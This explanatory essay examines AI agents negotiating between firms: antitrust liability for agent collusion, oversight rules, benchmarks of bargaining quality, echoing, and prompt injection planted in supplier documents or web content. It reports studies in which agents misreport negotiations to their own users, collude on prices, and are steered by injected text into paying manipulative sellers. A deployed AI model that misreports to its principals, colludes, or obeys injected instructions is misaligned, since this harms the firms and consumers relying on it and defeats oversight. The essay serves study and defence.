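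In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of May 2026, Glad, the acting head of criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, discussed when using an algorithm becomes a crime. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, he argued that software "cannot launder collusion" but accepted that a criminal case requires criminal intent. Prosecutors would look at human decisions and ask whether somebody knowingly used a system to do what they couldn't lawfully do directly, so on this approach two agents can't commit the crime by themselves. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors had agreed.

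Civil liability could go further. An EU company is liable for what its employees do in their jobs, even if its managers knew nothing about it. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an outside consultant had used one company's draft bid to prepare bids for two of its rivals. The court held that a company is liable for such a consultant if the consultant in fact worked under its direction or control, if the company knew what the consultant and the rivals were doing, or if it could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk.

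An AI agent is more like an employee than a consultant, because the firm writes its instructions and can switch it off. If Summit's agent promised Cascade's agent that it would stay at $93.50, a European court could reasonably treat the promise as Summit's. Even under the rule for consultants, Summit might be liable if it had threatened its agent over margins and let it message competitors, because experiments have already shown that these conditions can lead to collusion.

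*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) objects that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the traditional sense to an AI agent, and hard to distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. The objection is strong when agents only watch prices but weaker when they exchange written promises, because a court can read the messages and ask what they would mean if two sales managers had sent them. Contract law already binds firms to deals that no employee read, and it would be odd if a firm could enforce its agent's bargain with a customer but disown its agent's bargain with a competitor.

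Two agents can probably make an agreement that is grounds for a fine or a damages claim, even if no person intended the agreement. No court has confirmed this for language models.

### Collusion through a shared intermediary

Competitors can collude without contacting each other if they all deal with the same intermediary. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system used by many travel agencies sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or showed in some other way that they hadn't. But the fact that the operator had sent the message was not enough by itself to prove that an agency knew about it.

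If a marketplace sent such a message to Summit's agent, the agent would process it, but perhaps nobody at Summit would see it. It would then be unclear whether Summit "knew" about the message. Judges face the same problem when one agent accepts another's absurd price. A firm can avoid this dispute by having its agent forward any message about competitors' prices to a person, who can then object in writing.

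The best-known American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024 for basing those recommendations on competing landlords' private data. A consent judgment of November 2025 bars RealPage from using real-time, granular pricing data, according to another article on Mondaq. The judgment also requires the private data that trains its models to be at least a year old and provides for a court-appointed monitor.

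California went further with a 2025 amendment to its antitrust law, Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

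If Summit and Cascade rented the same sales agent and it set each firm's price using the other's data, the agent would fit California's definition. A court would still need evidence of a conspiracy or coercion. The retailer's own buying agent doesn't seem to fit, because only the retailer uses it. Buyers have always done what that agent does when it tells Cascade about Summit's $92.24 to get a lower price. Epstein Becker Green's account of the speech suggests that this would change only if the suppliers understood that their private data would help set their competitors' prices, and took part on that basis. A buyer that wants cheap tents has no reason to arrange this, although a retailer that profits from high prices in every shop might.

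Prosecutors are interested in language models as intermediaries. MLex's *US DOJ enforcer says Antitrust Division thinking on AI pricing conspiracies* (2026) reported that the Antitrust Division would focus on AI as the hub of pricing arrangements. But the law firm A&O Shearman points out that the criminal law on pricing algorithms remains untested in court. A 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal, and in the housing case the Justice Department considered criminal charges before choosing civil ones.

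### What other authorities have said

Competition authorities elsewhere have mostly issued warnings. Singapore's commission found in its first study of AI markets that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors, according to Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026). On 2 December 2026 Natalie Harsdorf, head of Austria's authority, said monitoring competition becomes more important as people depend more on AI. According to trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026), she said price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms is already an issue in the United States. France's Autorité de la concurrence has published a formal opinion on competition in the AI agents sector, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026).

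*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a statement by Britain's competition authority and three other regulators, sets out how existing law applies to AI agents. It covers personal agents, such as one that shops for its owner, not agents that negotiate between companies.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight hardly touch negotiating agents, because they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and article 26 requires the organisations using them to monitor their operation. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems intended for listed uses such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and biometrics, and buying tents is not a listed use.

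*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) explains that a general-purpose agent doesn't become high-risk merely because somebody could use it for a listed purpose. A firm that does use it for such a purpose takes on the provider's duties. An agent could therefore count as high-risk when it decides the terms of individual workers' contracts, but would not when it buys their desks. The Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI also doesn't apply between two agents, because it covers only direct interaction with humans.

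The Act as passed in 2024 set most of the high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The tent purchase would fall outside these duties on any of those dates.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act faces significant obstacles because legislators wrote it before agents were widely used. Hacker and Holweg are less critical and see no urgent need for a new legal category, but they want oversight to shift to the "orchestration layer", the software that divides a task among several agents, passes information between them and resolves their conflicts. They argue that new risks arise where agents interact, so testing each agent separately isn't enough. For high-risk uses, they propose a mandatory protocol that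 sets how often people must review the agents and what they must check and record.

This argument is sound when all the agents belong to one company. It is harder to apply to the retailer and Cascade, because no orchestration layer coordinates both firms' agents unless they negotiate on a marketplace that runs one. Otherwise, legislators would have to create something for an authority to supervise, or give it access to both firms' systems.

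Two of Hacker and Holweg's other proposals would apply to ordinary commerce because they are part of contract law. A statute would list deals that no agent may conclude alone, possibly including those above €1 million. Agents would also carry a machine-readable certificate of their authority, graded like a traffic light. Although these rules would protect the firms from disastrous commitments, they wouldn't spare campers a $150 minimum price.

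### Opening both firms' files

Competition authorities can already demand records from both the retailer and Cascade, a power neither company has. The European Commission can require companies to supply information and can inspect their premises, and American investigators can similarly compel documents. Glad argued that his division is already equipped to investigate algorithmic cases, and cited its Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which looks for rigged bids in public purchasing.

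Authorities normally use these powers only after somebody becomes suspicious. They have long relied on leniency, which spares the first member of a cartel to confess. That works when a sales manager knows about the cartel and worries that another member will confess first. If the agents came to coordinate without being told to, perhaps nobody at either firm knows there is anything to confess.

Supporters of stronger oversight want authorities to monitor negotiations continuously. Reid and colleagues describe a version for shared marketplaces, in which firms must hand over monitoring data from their agents. The marketplace then looks for prices that move together and bids that reinforce each other, and can suspend the agents involved. A public authority could do the same across an industry.

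The main objection is that the problem may be small. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had started using language models for pricing too recently to produce public data at scale. The best field evidence comes from older software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three stations after they adopted pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues note that this happened only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Petrol stations display their prices publicly, though, unlike suppliers in a private negotiation. The stations' algorithms also had no explicit way to communicate, so an authority that read every file might have found high prices but no illegal agreement.

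Continuous access would also be expensive and risky. Hacker and Holweg doubt that it makes sense to log every step an agent takes, given the storage and energy required. An authority that collected the logs would be as vulnerable to leaks as a marketplace operator, and leaked reserve prices could help sellers across an industry stop competing.

A cheaper rule would require each firm to keep its agent's instructions and messages for a few years and hand them over when an authority has grounds to ask. Nobody outside the firm would see a reserve price until then. The first warning could come from buyers, who see quotes from several suppliers at once. If Summit, Cascade and Alpine stopped at the same price in ten purchases in a row, the retailer would have evidence and a reason to report it. But the retailer would have no reason to report the $150 minimum, because it profits from that deal. Campers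 would see only identical prices in every shop, so an authority would have to notice the pattern in retail prices and ask the firms for their files.

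## Whether a reviewer who sees one side can spot a bad deal

It is harder for a retailer to notice that its own agent bargains badly than that its suppliers all stop at the same price. If the agent pays too much, nobody has colluded and the supplier is pleased, so only the retailer's own staff have a reason to complain.

The view that each firm should answer for its own agent depends on whether its staff can tell when the agent overpays. If they can, they can lower its price ceiling, replace the model or go back to human buyers, and nobody outside the firm needs to get involved. If they can't, the firm keeps losing money, and the case for an agreement with the supplier, a neutral record or a public authority gets stronger.

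### A deal at $97

Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to $100 for a pump, and the seller's agent may accept as little as $80. They agree on $97. Both firms gain at any price between $80 and $100, so they have $20 to divide, and the seller gets $17 of it. The deal passes every check the buyer's reviewer makes against the mandate: the price is under the ceiling, the supplier is on the approved list, and the contract has no forbidden clauses.

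Researchers usually score a buyer's agent by how much of the stake it keeps:

buyer's share = (ceiling − price) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The buyer's share here is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. If the seller's floor had been $96, the same price would have given the buyer 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, and the agent would have done well. The reviewer can't tell which case it is without knowing the floor, and can't learn the floor from the messages.

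In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast negotiation with mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. To grade negotiating agents, they replaced the counterparty with a simulator whose lowest acceptable price, urgency and tactics they had set. They tested 13 models. The leading ones nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the value at stake they kept. A purchasing manager who saw that 99% of negotiations ended in a contract would therefore know very little about whether the contracts were any good.

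In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, four models each negotiated to buy a product from the same seller's agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash. Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyers captured almost none of the value at stake. The benchmark also graded each buyer's conduct against that of a sensible negotiator, who gathers information first, opens with a favourable offer and concedes only when better options have run out. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got a poor price in 95% of tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently but still got a poor price in about 90%.

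A firm could grade conduct in much the same way from its own logs, without knowing the seller's floor. That check would have flagged GPT-4.1 and passed the other three models. All four now have successors, and Microsoft used only one model as the seller, so the percentages may not apply to other models. But a careful-looking transcript is weak evidence of a good price.

The one clue these buyers left was the price, because an agent that keeps none of the stake pays close to its ceiling, and the reviewer knows the ceiling. One price near the ceiling, such as $99.50, means little, but fifty in a row should make the reviewer suspicious. Even then, the deals may be fine, because a purchasing department that knows its market well will set its ceiling close to the lowest price sellers can accept.

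### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, describes an office marketplace where Claude agents traded employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. The marketplace also tested whether people notice when their agent is doing badly. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their prices and how their agents should bargain. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

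Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

Because the same people offered the same things in every market, Anthropic could compare what each item sold for across markets, which an ordinary trader can't do. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $35 when Haiku was. For the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The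 average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost people roughly an eighth of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which model had produced which. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

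These people had more information than a company's reviewer would, because Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets, while a reviewer sees only the deal that happened. But a fairness rating isn't quite a judgement about price, and someone with a new snowboard may care more about having it than about $2.45. A professional buyer who knows what pumps cost might be better at spotting a bad deal.

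The traders were also volunteers from one company, dealing in small sums with colleagues, and one asked for a gentle agent to avoid looking like a haggler. Anthropic deliberately left out human approval and doesn't recommend doing so in real use. An approver would surely have stopped the agent that bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Whether an approver would have stopped the $38 bike sale is much less clear, since $38 is a believable price for a broken bike.

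Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to the prices it got, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. A reviewer who responds to poor results by rewriting the instructions in a tougher tone may therefore change very little.

### Overspending and loss-making contracts

Some failures are much easier to see than a poor share of the stake. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so in some negotiations the right choice was to make no deal.

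As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. The other seven models did so in 0.4% to 4.8% of cases. As sellers, the models sold for less than the wholesale cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases. Several buyers also paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it, often after the seller asked about the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller raised its price to match.

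Agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of that difference arises because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can only close deals at a discount. Still, the firm that paid $97 for a pump might have saved money by setting a ceiling of $92, though it would have risked losing the deal if the seller's floor was higher.

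Zhu and colleagues measured how much money a weaker agent loses its owner by comparing mismatched pairs with two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. The comparison uses only 39 negotiations that every pair completed. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 was already old then, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would do.

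In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used mostly newer models and a game closer to wholesale purchasing. A shop's agent and a manufacturer's agent have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. Only the shop's agent knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. Both agents have instructions to refuse any contract that would lose money.

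Suppose the shop expects to sell about 40 units, and its agent agrees to take 60 for $2,700. The shop can expect about $2,400 in revenue, so it would lose about $300 on a contract its agent should have refused. Liang and Xu call such a contract irrational. They ran 9,840 negotiations in all, and the table gives the results from their main experiment, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

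| Tier | Models | Irrational contracts | Joint profit, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 96.4% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% | 91.0% |

Most of the irrational contracts came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). These are old models, and the only two of the nine that don't reason before they answer. A firm with a recent flagship model faces little risk of this, but one that put a cheap model into its purchasing software two years ago may have a serious problem. It can protect itself by having ordinary software calculate the expected profit before the agent accepts, since the calculation needs only the firm's own figures.

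The agents also took about three rounds to agree, compared with an average of 1.25 in the theoretical solution. Each extra round in the main experiment reduced the value of the deal, so the delay cost 21% to 34% of the possible profit, depending on how impatient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test. A round between two agents takes seconds, so a firm buying pumps would lose almost nothing from the delay unless a person had to approve each offer.

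The results on how the agents divided the profit are more troubling for a reviewer. When both sides ran on the same model, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max took 91% as a buyer against a copy of itself but only 61% against Gemini-3-Pro. It did so well against its copy largely because it is a weak seller, keeping just 27% when it sold to the other two companies' flagship models. A firm that tests its agent only against a copy of itself could badly misjudge how well the agent negotiates.

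Liang and Xu recommend simulating the exact pairing of vendors before letting the agents negotiate. This is sensible for a firm that controls both sides, but a retailer can do it only if it knows which model its supplier uses, and the Agent2Agent standard doesn't provide that information.

### Echoing

An agent can also stop representing its principal without breaking any limit. Researchers at Salesforce call it echoing when an agent drops its role and adopts its counterparty's. In a hotel booking described in *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), the hotel's agent offers a room with late checkout for $160. The customer's agent replies that it has saved the offer "for you" and asks whether it can help with anything else, as if it worked for the hotel.

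The researchers paired 22 versions of a customer's agent with three versions of a seller's agent and ran more than 2,500 conversations. Most were about hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies, but some were medical consultations included for comparison. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had abandoned its role. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 91% of a sample of 150.

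In the commercial conversations, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the subject. Models that reason before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that don't, and letting them reason for longer made no difference. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in roughly two-thirds of its conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. Explicitly reminding the agent that it represented only the customer did not stop echoing in the models most prone to it.

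Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so short negotiations are safer. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated dialogue, suggests that the two agents can set off a feedback loop. Once one agent slips out of its role, the other reads its odd message and continues from it, which may lead the other to slip too. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents. They suspect that this is because companies train models mainly to act as helpful staff, so a model playing a customer drifts back to that role. If they are right, buyers face more risk than sellers.

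The most effective remedy was to make the agent fill in two fields with every reply, one for its role and one for the message. Echoing fell to 9%. The researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which echoed most often, so 32.8% and 9% aren't directly comparable. But a firm can add the role field to its own agent without the other firm's cooperation.

It is less clear how much harm echoing does. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, and Shekkizhar and colleagues reasonably argue that completion rates hide the problem. But they don't measure the harm, and one of their examples turned out well for the side whose agent was confused. A car dealer's agent offered a Toyota for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The buyer's agent answered as if it were the salesman, saying it could include the camera and keep the total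 at $35,000, and the dealer's agent agreed.

Echoing is one of the easier failures for a reviewer to catch because the strange sentences are in messages that both firms hold, but a person or a program still has to read them. The models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, so a firm should measure how often the model it uses echoes.

### When the agent describes its own negotiation

A busy reviewer may ask the agent what happened instead of reading the messages. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, show why this is risky. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Some agents worked only from written instructions, and others could consult a user, played by another language model, who couldn't see the agent's messages to the other side.

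Having a user raised the payout by 13.7% on average, but in 13% of negotiations the agent misreported events to its own user or left out an important alternative. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported in 46% of its negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 15.1% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.3%. The payout did not indicate which users had received a false account.

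A simulated user who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" got no better a deal than an absent one, and was still misled or pressured by the agent in 8.6% of negotiations. Real managers may behave differently. Even so, a firm should show its reviewers the actual offers next to the agent's summary, and software can compare the two.

### What each kind of record reveals

| Failure | Where a reviewer can find it | What the reviewer compares |
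|---|---|---|
| The price breaks the mandate | One deal | The price and the agent's limit |
| The contract loses money | One deal | The terms and the firm's own costs or sales forecast |
| The agent echoes its counterparty | One deal | The messages and the agent's role |
| The agent misreports to its own firm | One deal | The messages and the agent's summary |
| The agent usually pays close to its ceiling | Many deals | The firm's own prices and ceilings |
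| The agent gives back a discount it had won | Many deals | Prices from the same supplier over time |
| Another model would have got a better price | Many deals | Similar purchases by both models |
| The agent keeps only 15% of the stake | The other firm's files | The price and both firms' limits |

Software can do most of the checks on a single deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties that the law expects of a human agent into automatic checks on an AI agent's log. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the correct outcome without breaching any of the three duties that count towards the main score. A firm could run checks like these on every negotiation, including the thousands that no person will read.

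A reviewer can also compare a supplier's prices over time, though this takes more patience. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run a simulated business, compared each price an agent agreed to with the lowest it had already negotiated with that supplier. One agent accepted a higher price than it had negotiated earlier, while another kept getting lower prices all year. Any one of the first agent's purchases might look reasonable on its own. A firm can make a rough version of this comparison from its invoices, but it can't easily tell whether a price rose because its agent forgot the earlier one or because the supplier's costs went up.

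### Auditing by repeated runs

A firm can have its AI agent repeat a negotiation as often as it likes with no memory of earlier runs, which it can't ask of a human buyer. Repeated runs are useful because an agent given the same task can behave well one day and badly the next. In an early version of the MACH Alliance prototype, the buying agent paid its full limit in 3 of 20 runs. If the true rate is 15%, a reviewer who checks one randomly chosen deal has an 85% chance of missing the problem, compared with 44% for five deals and 4% for twenty.

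In a simulation, the firm also knows the counterparty's floor, because the firm sets it. To test the agent that paid $97, staff would build a seller's agent with a floor of $80, run the negotiation a few hundred times and calculate the buyer's share each time. They would then vary the floor and the seller's tactics. Zhang and colleagues put each of their models through the same 1,800 negotiations with six kinds of counterparty, one of which bargained hard. Some had no price that suited both sides, which tested whether the agent would walk away.

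They score an agent by multiplying the proportion of possible deals it closes by the average share it keeps when it closes one. An agent that closes 95% of possible deals and keeps 20% of the stake scores 19%, while one that closes 80% and keeps 50% scores 40%. A firm that counted only completed deals would choose the first agent, despite its lower score.

The test is reliable only if the simulated supplier behaves like a real one. The prototype's buying agent looked weak or very skilled depending on how the engineers had set up the simulated suppliers. A real supplier can also switch models without telling its customers, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

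Firms that buy often could instead copy Anthropic's design with live purchases. A retailer would randomly assign half of its routine orders to a second model and compare what the two pay for the same goods. The suppliers wouldn't have to do anything, but the retailer would need many orders. Anthropic used 782 transactions, in four markets selling the same items, to measure gaps of $2 to $3. A firm that buys 30 pumps a year would learn very little. The comparison also wouldn't reveal that both models negotiate badly if each kept only 15% of the stake.

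### Which views this supports

The evidence mostly supports leaving each firm to watch its own agent, provided it actually does. A firm can use its own files to catch broken limits, loss-making contracts, echoing and false summaries.

A reviewer can't spot the $97 deal, but that doesn't mean somebody else should. Companies with human buyers have never known their suppliers' floors either, and a supplier doesn't wrong a customer by making a good profit. Competition normally protects the buyer. If another seller quotes $85 for the same pump, the reviewer can see that $97 is too much without knowing anybody's floor. This protection is weakest when there is only one possible supplier, so a simulation is most worthwhile before those purchases.

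A framework agreement could help a little by requiring each firm to tell the other when it changes its agent's model, so that the other can repeat its tests. A neutral third party could in principle do more. Both firms would tell it their limits before negotiating, and it would later tell the buyer what share of the gap between those limits its agent had kept. But a buyer that knows its ceiling, the price and its share can calculate the seller's floor, so the third party would have to report only averages over many suppliers. Either firm could also lie about its limit, as it could with a shared agent.

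Public testing of agents would be a better response to poor bargaining than public monitoring of live negotiations, which would be excessive. Liang and Xu's comparison of nine models is the sort of information a small manufacturer needs before it picks an agent, but it goes out of date whenever a vendor releases a new version. A public body or trade association could repeat such tests and publish the results without seeing any firm's reserve price. Small firms would probably benefit most, since they are more likely to choose a cheap model and less able to pay for thousands of simulated negotiations.

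## What happens when one firm's agent manipulates the other's

A buyer's agent can also overpay because of something the supplier wrote. Suppose the retailer's agent is about to buy 100 tents from Cascade at $91.68 each, reads Cascade's attached product specification, and then accepts $94. The price is within the mandate, so a reviewer would probably see an ordinary disappointing deal. But if hidden text in the specification changed the agent's behaviour, the retailer lost $232 through something closer to tampering than to bargaining.

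### Why negotiating agents are exposed

Hidden text can work this way because a language model receives everything as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). The retailer's instructions and Cascade's specification are both in that sequence. Developers train models to give their owner's instructions priority, but carefully chosen wording can defeat that training. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by keeping commands separate from the data that users type in. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models.

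A negotiating agent has to read the other side's messages to do its job, so its firm can't protect it by blocking them. This makes it harder to protect than an email assistant, where a firm can reduce the danger by blocking mail from strangers.

Either agent could be manipulated through the text it reads. The retailer's agent reads Cascade's offers, product listings and attachments, and the directory entry describing Cascade's agent. Cascade's agent reads the retailer's request for a quotation, purchase terms and delivery notes, any of which could contain text meant to make it reveal its $89 floor.

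Someone outside both firms can also manipulate the agents by planting text in material that both may read, such as a freight company's price list or a customer review. This text can make either agent act against both firms' interests, for example by getting the two agents to agree to send part of the payment to an outside account. Attackers have already tried something similar. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

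Researchers keep finding new ways to attack AI agents. In July 2026, four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traced all four to the same flaw. One of the attacks poisoned an agent's memory. A purchasing agent that keeps notes between deals could read a planted sentence in March and act on it in June, while negotiating with a different supplier.

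### From hard bargaining to injection

Negotiators try to influence each other, so a rule against all influence would forbid negotiation. The table lists five tactics Cascade's agent might use, starting with the mildest.

| Tactic | What Cascade's agent does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | Refuses to go below $93 and threatens to end the talks | Allowed |
| Bluffing | Calls $91.68 its final price, though it would accept $89 | Usually allowed |
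| False urgency | Invents another buyer who will take the tents at noon | Possibly misrepresentation |
| Lying | Claims a fire-safety certificate that the tents don't have | Misrepresentation, so the retailer can usually undo the deal |
| Injection | Sends text that poses as an instruction from the retailer | Unsettled, but probably grounds for undoing the deal |

Bluffing about a reserve price is acceptable because both sides expect it. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under the official comment, a negotiator's price estimates and intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily fall outside that rule. Inventing a rival buyer is harder to excuse because whether a buyer exists is a question of fact.

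A lie to the retailer's agent is wrongful, but it is still persuasion, because the agent weighs the false reason to buy as its instructions require. Prompt injection changes whose instructions the agent follows, which interferes with how it weighs reasons. The injected text may contain no false claim about the tents, so a firm that only checks its supplier's facts would miss it.

One way to draw the line is to count a message as interference if it depends on the agent mistaking who is speaking. To test this, imagine that every passage is labelled with its true author. A bluff or a lie labelled "from Cascade" can still work, but text posing as the retailer's instruction would no longer work, because Cascade has no authority to instruct the retailer's agent.

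Some messages are harder to classify. Suppose Cascade's agent openly asks the retailer's agent to stop collecting quotes and accept today. This is persuasion, since human salespeople make the same request every day and the label would change nothing. The retailer is responsible if its agent obeys, as a badly built one might because the request reads like an order.

Suppose Cascade adds the tent's true wind rating to its specification in text that software can read but a person looking at the page can't see. This is still persuasion, since the rating is useful whoever supplies it, and online shops routinely publish product data for machines. But hiding the text is a nuisance because the retailer's reviewer and its agent are no longer reading the same document. A firm could reasonably refuse such files.

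The label test fails in a third case. Cascade's staff notice that the retailer's agent loses track of its instructions when it reads long documents, so they send it 300 pages of terms. Every page is true, and everyone knows who wrote it. Sending the pages for that purpose is interference, but many companies send terms that long simply because their lawyers wrote them that way. The two cases differ in purpose, and the evidence of Cascade's purpose is in its own files.

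### What happened in a simulated market

The most useful experiment on these tactics is Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The businesses were restaurants and contractors, and all the data was synthetic. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

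The researchers added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. Three versions used ordinary sales tricks: fake awards, invented reviews and popularity figures, and frightening claims about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, a milder one disguised as a system instruction to choose the business and a stronger one disguised as an emergency notice warning agents away from named rivals.

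Customers' agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were virtually unaffected by the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send all their payments to the manipulative business, and ordinary sales tricks also raised the amount it received. Fake awards and invented reviews worked especially well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, which are small open models that a firm might choose to save money.

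Businesses could also win by replying first, without writing anything false. Agents on every model chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it. A supplier that answers quickly is competing fairly, so the bias is a defect in the buyer's agent. The tent prototype's rule of waiting for every supplier's final answer removes it.

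The agents also did worse when they had too much information. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they bought minus what they paid) fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 4.3% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues didn't test a hostile seller, but a supplier might get a similar effect by listing the same tent under dozens of names or sending 300 pages of terms.

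All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers wrote each manipulative description in advance. A real counterparty can read the agent's reply and try again.

Getting an agent to reveal a secret can be even simpler. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers' agents disclosed their budgets when sellers merely asked. *Evolving Deception* (2026) shows why lies are hard to resist. In its setup, a client's agent chooses between two competing bidders using only the transcript of what they said, and one of its criteria is whether a bidder sounded professional, consistent and reliable. The agent cannot check a bidder's promises, so a fluent liar meets that criterion as well as an honest bidder does.

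### Current attack success rates

Laboratories now publish figures on how often injection works against their models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection but 97.13% robust against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect injection arrives in outside material the agent reads, such as a supplier's attachment.

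Anthropic published more detail in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which it has since replaced with a newer version. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tried to get the agent to do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Anthropic reports that the 15-attempt success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

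Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also used an attacking program that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The program made 200 attempts in each scenario. Some runs also used "probes", which check incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model, with reasoning on | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
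|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
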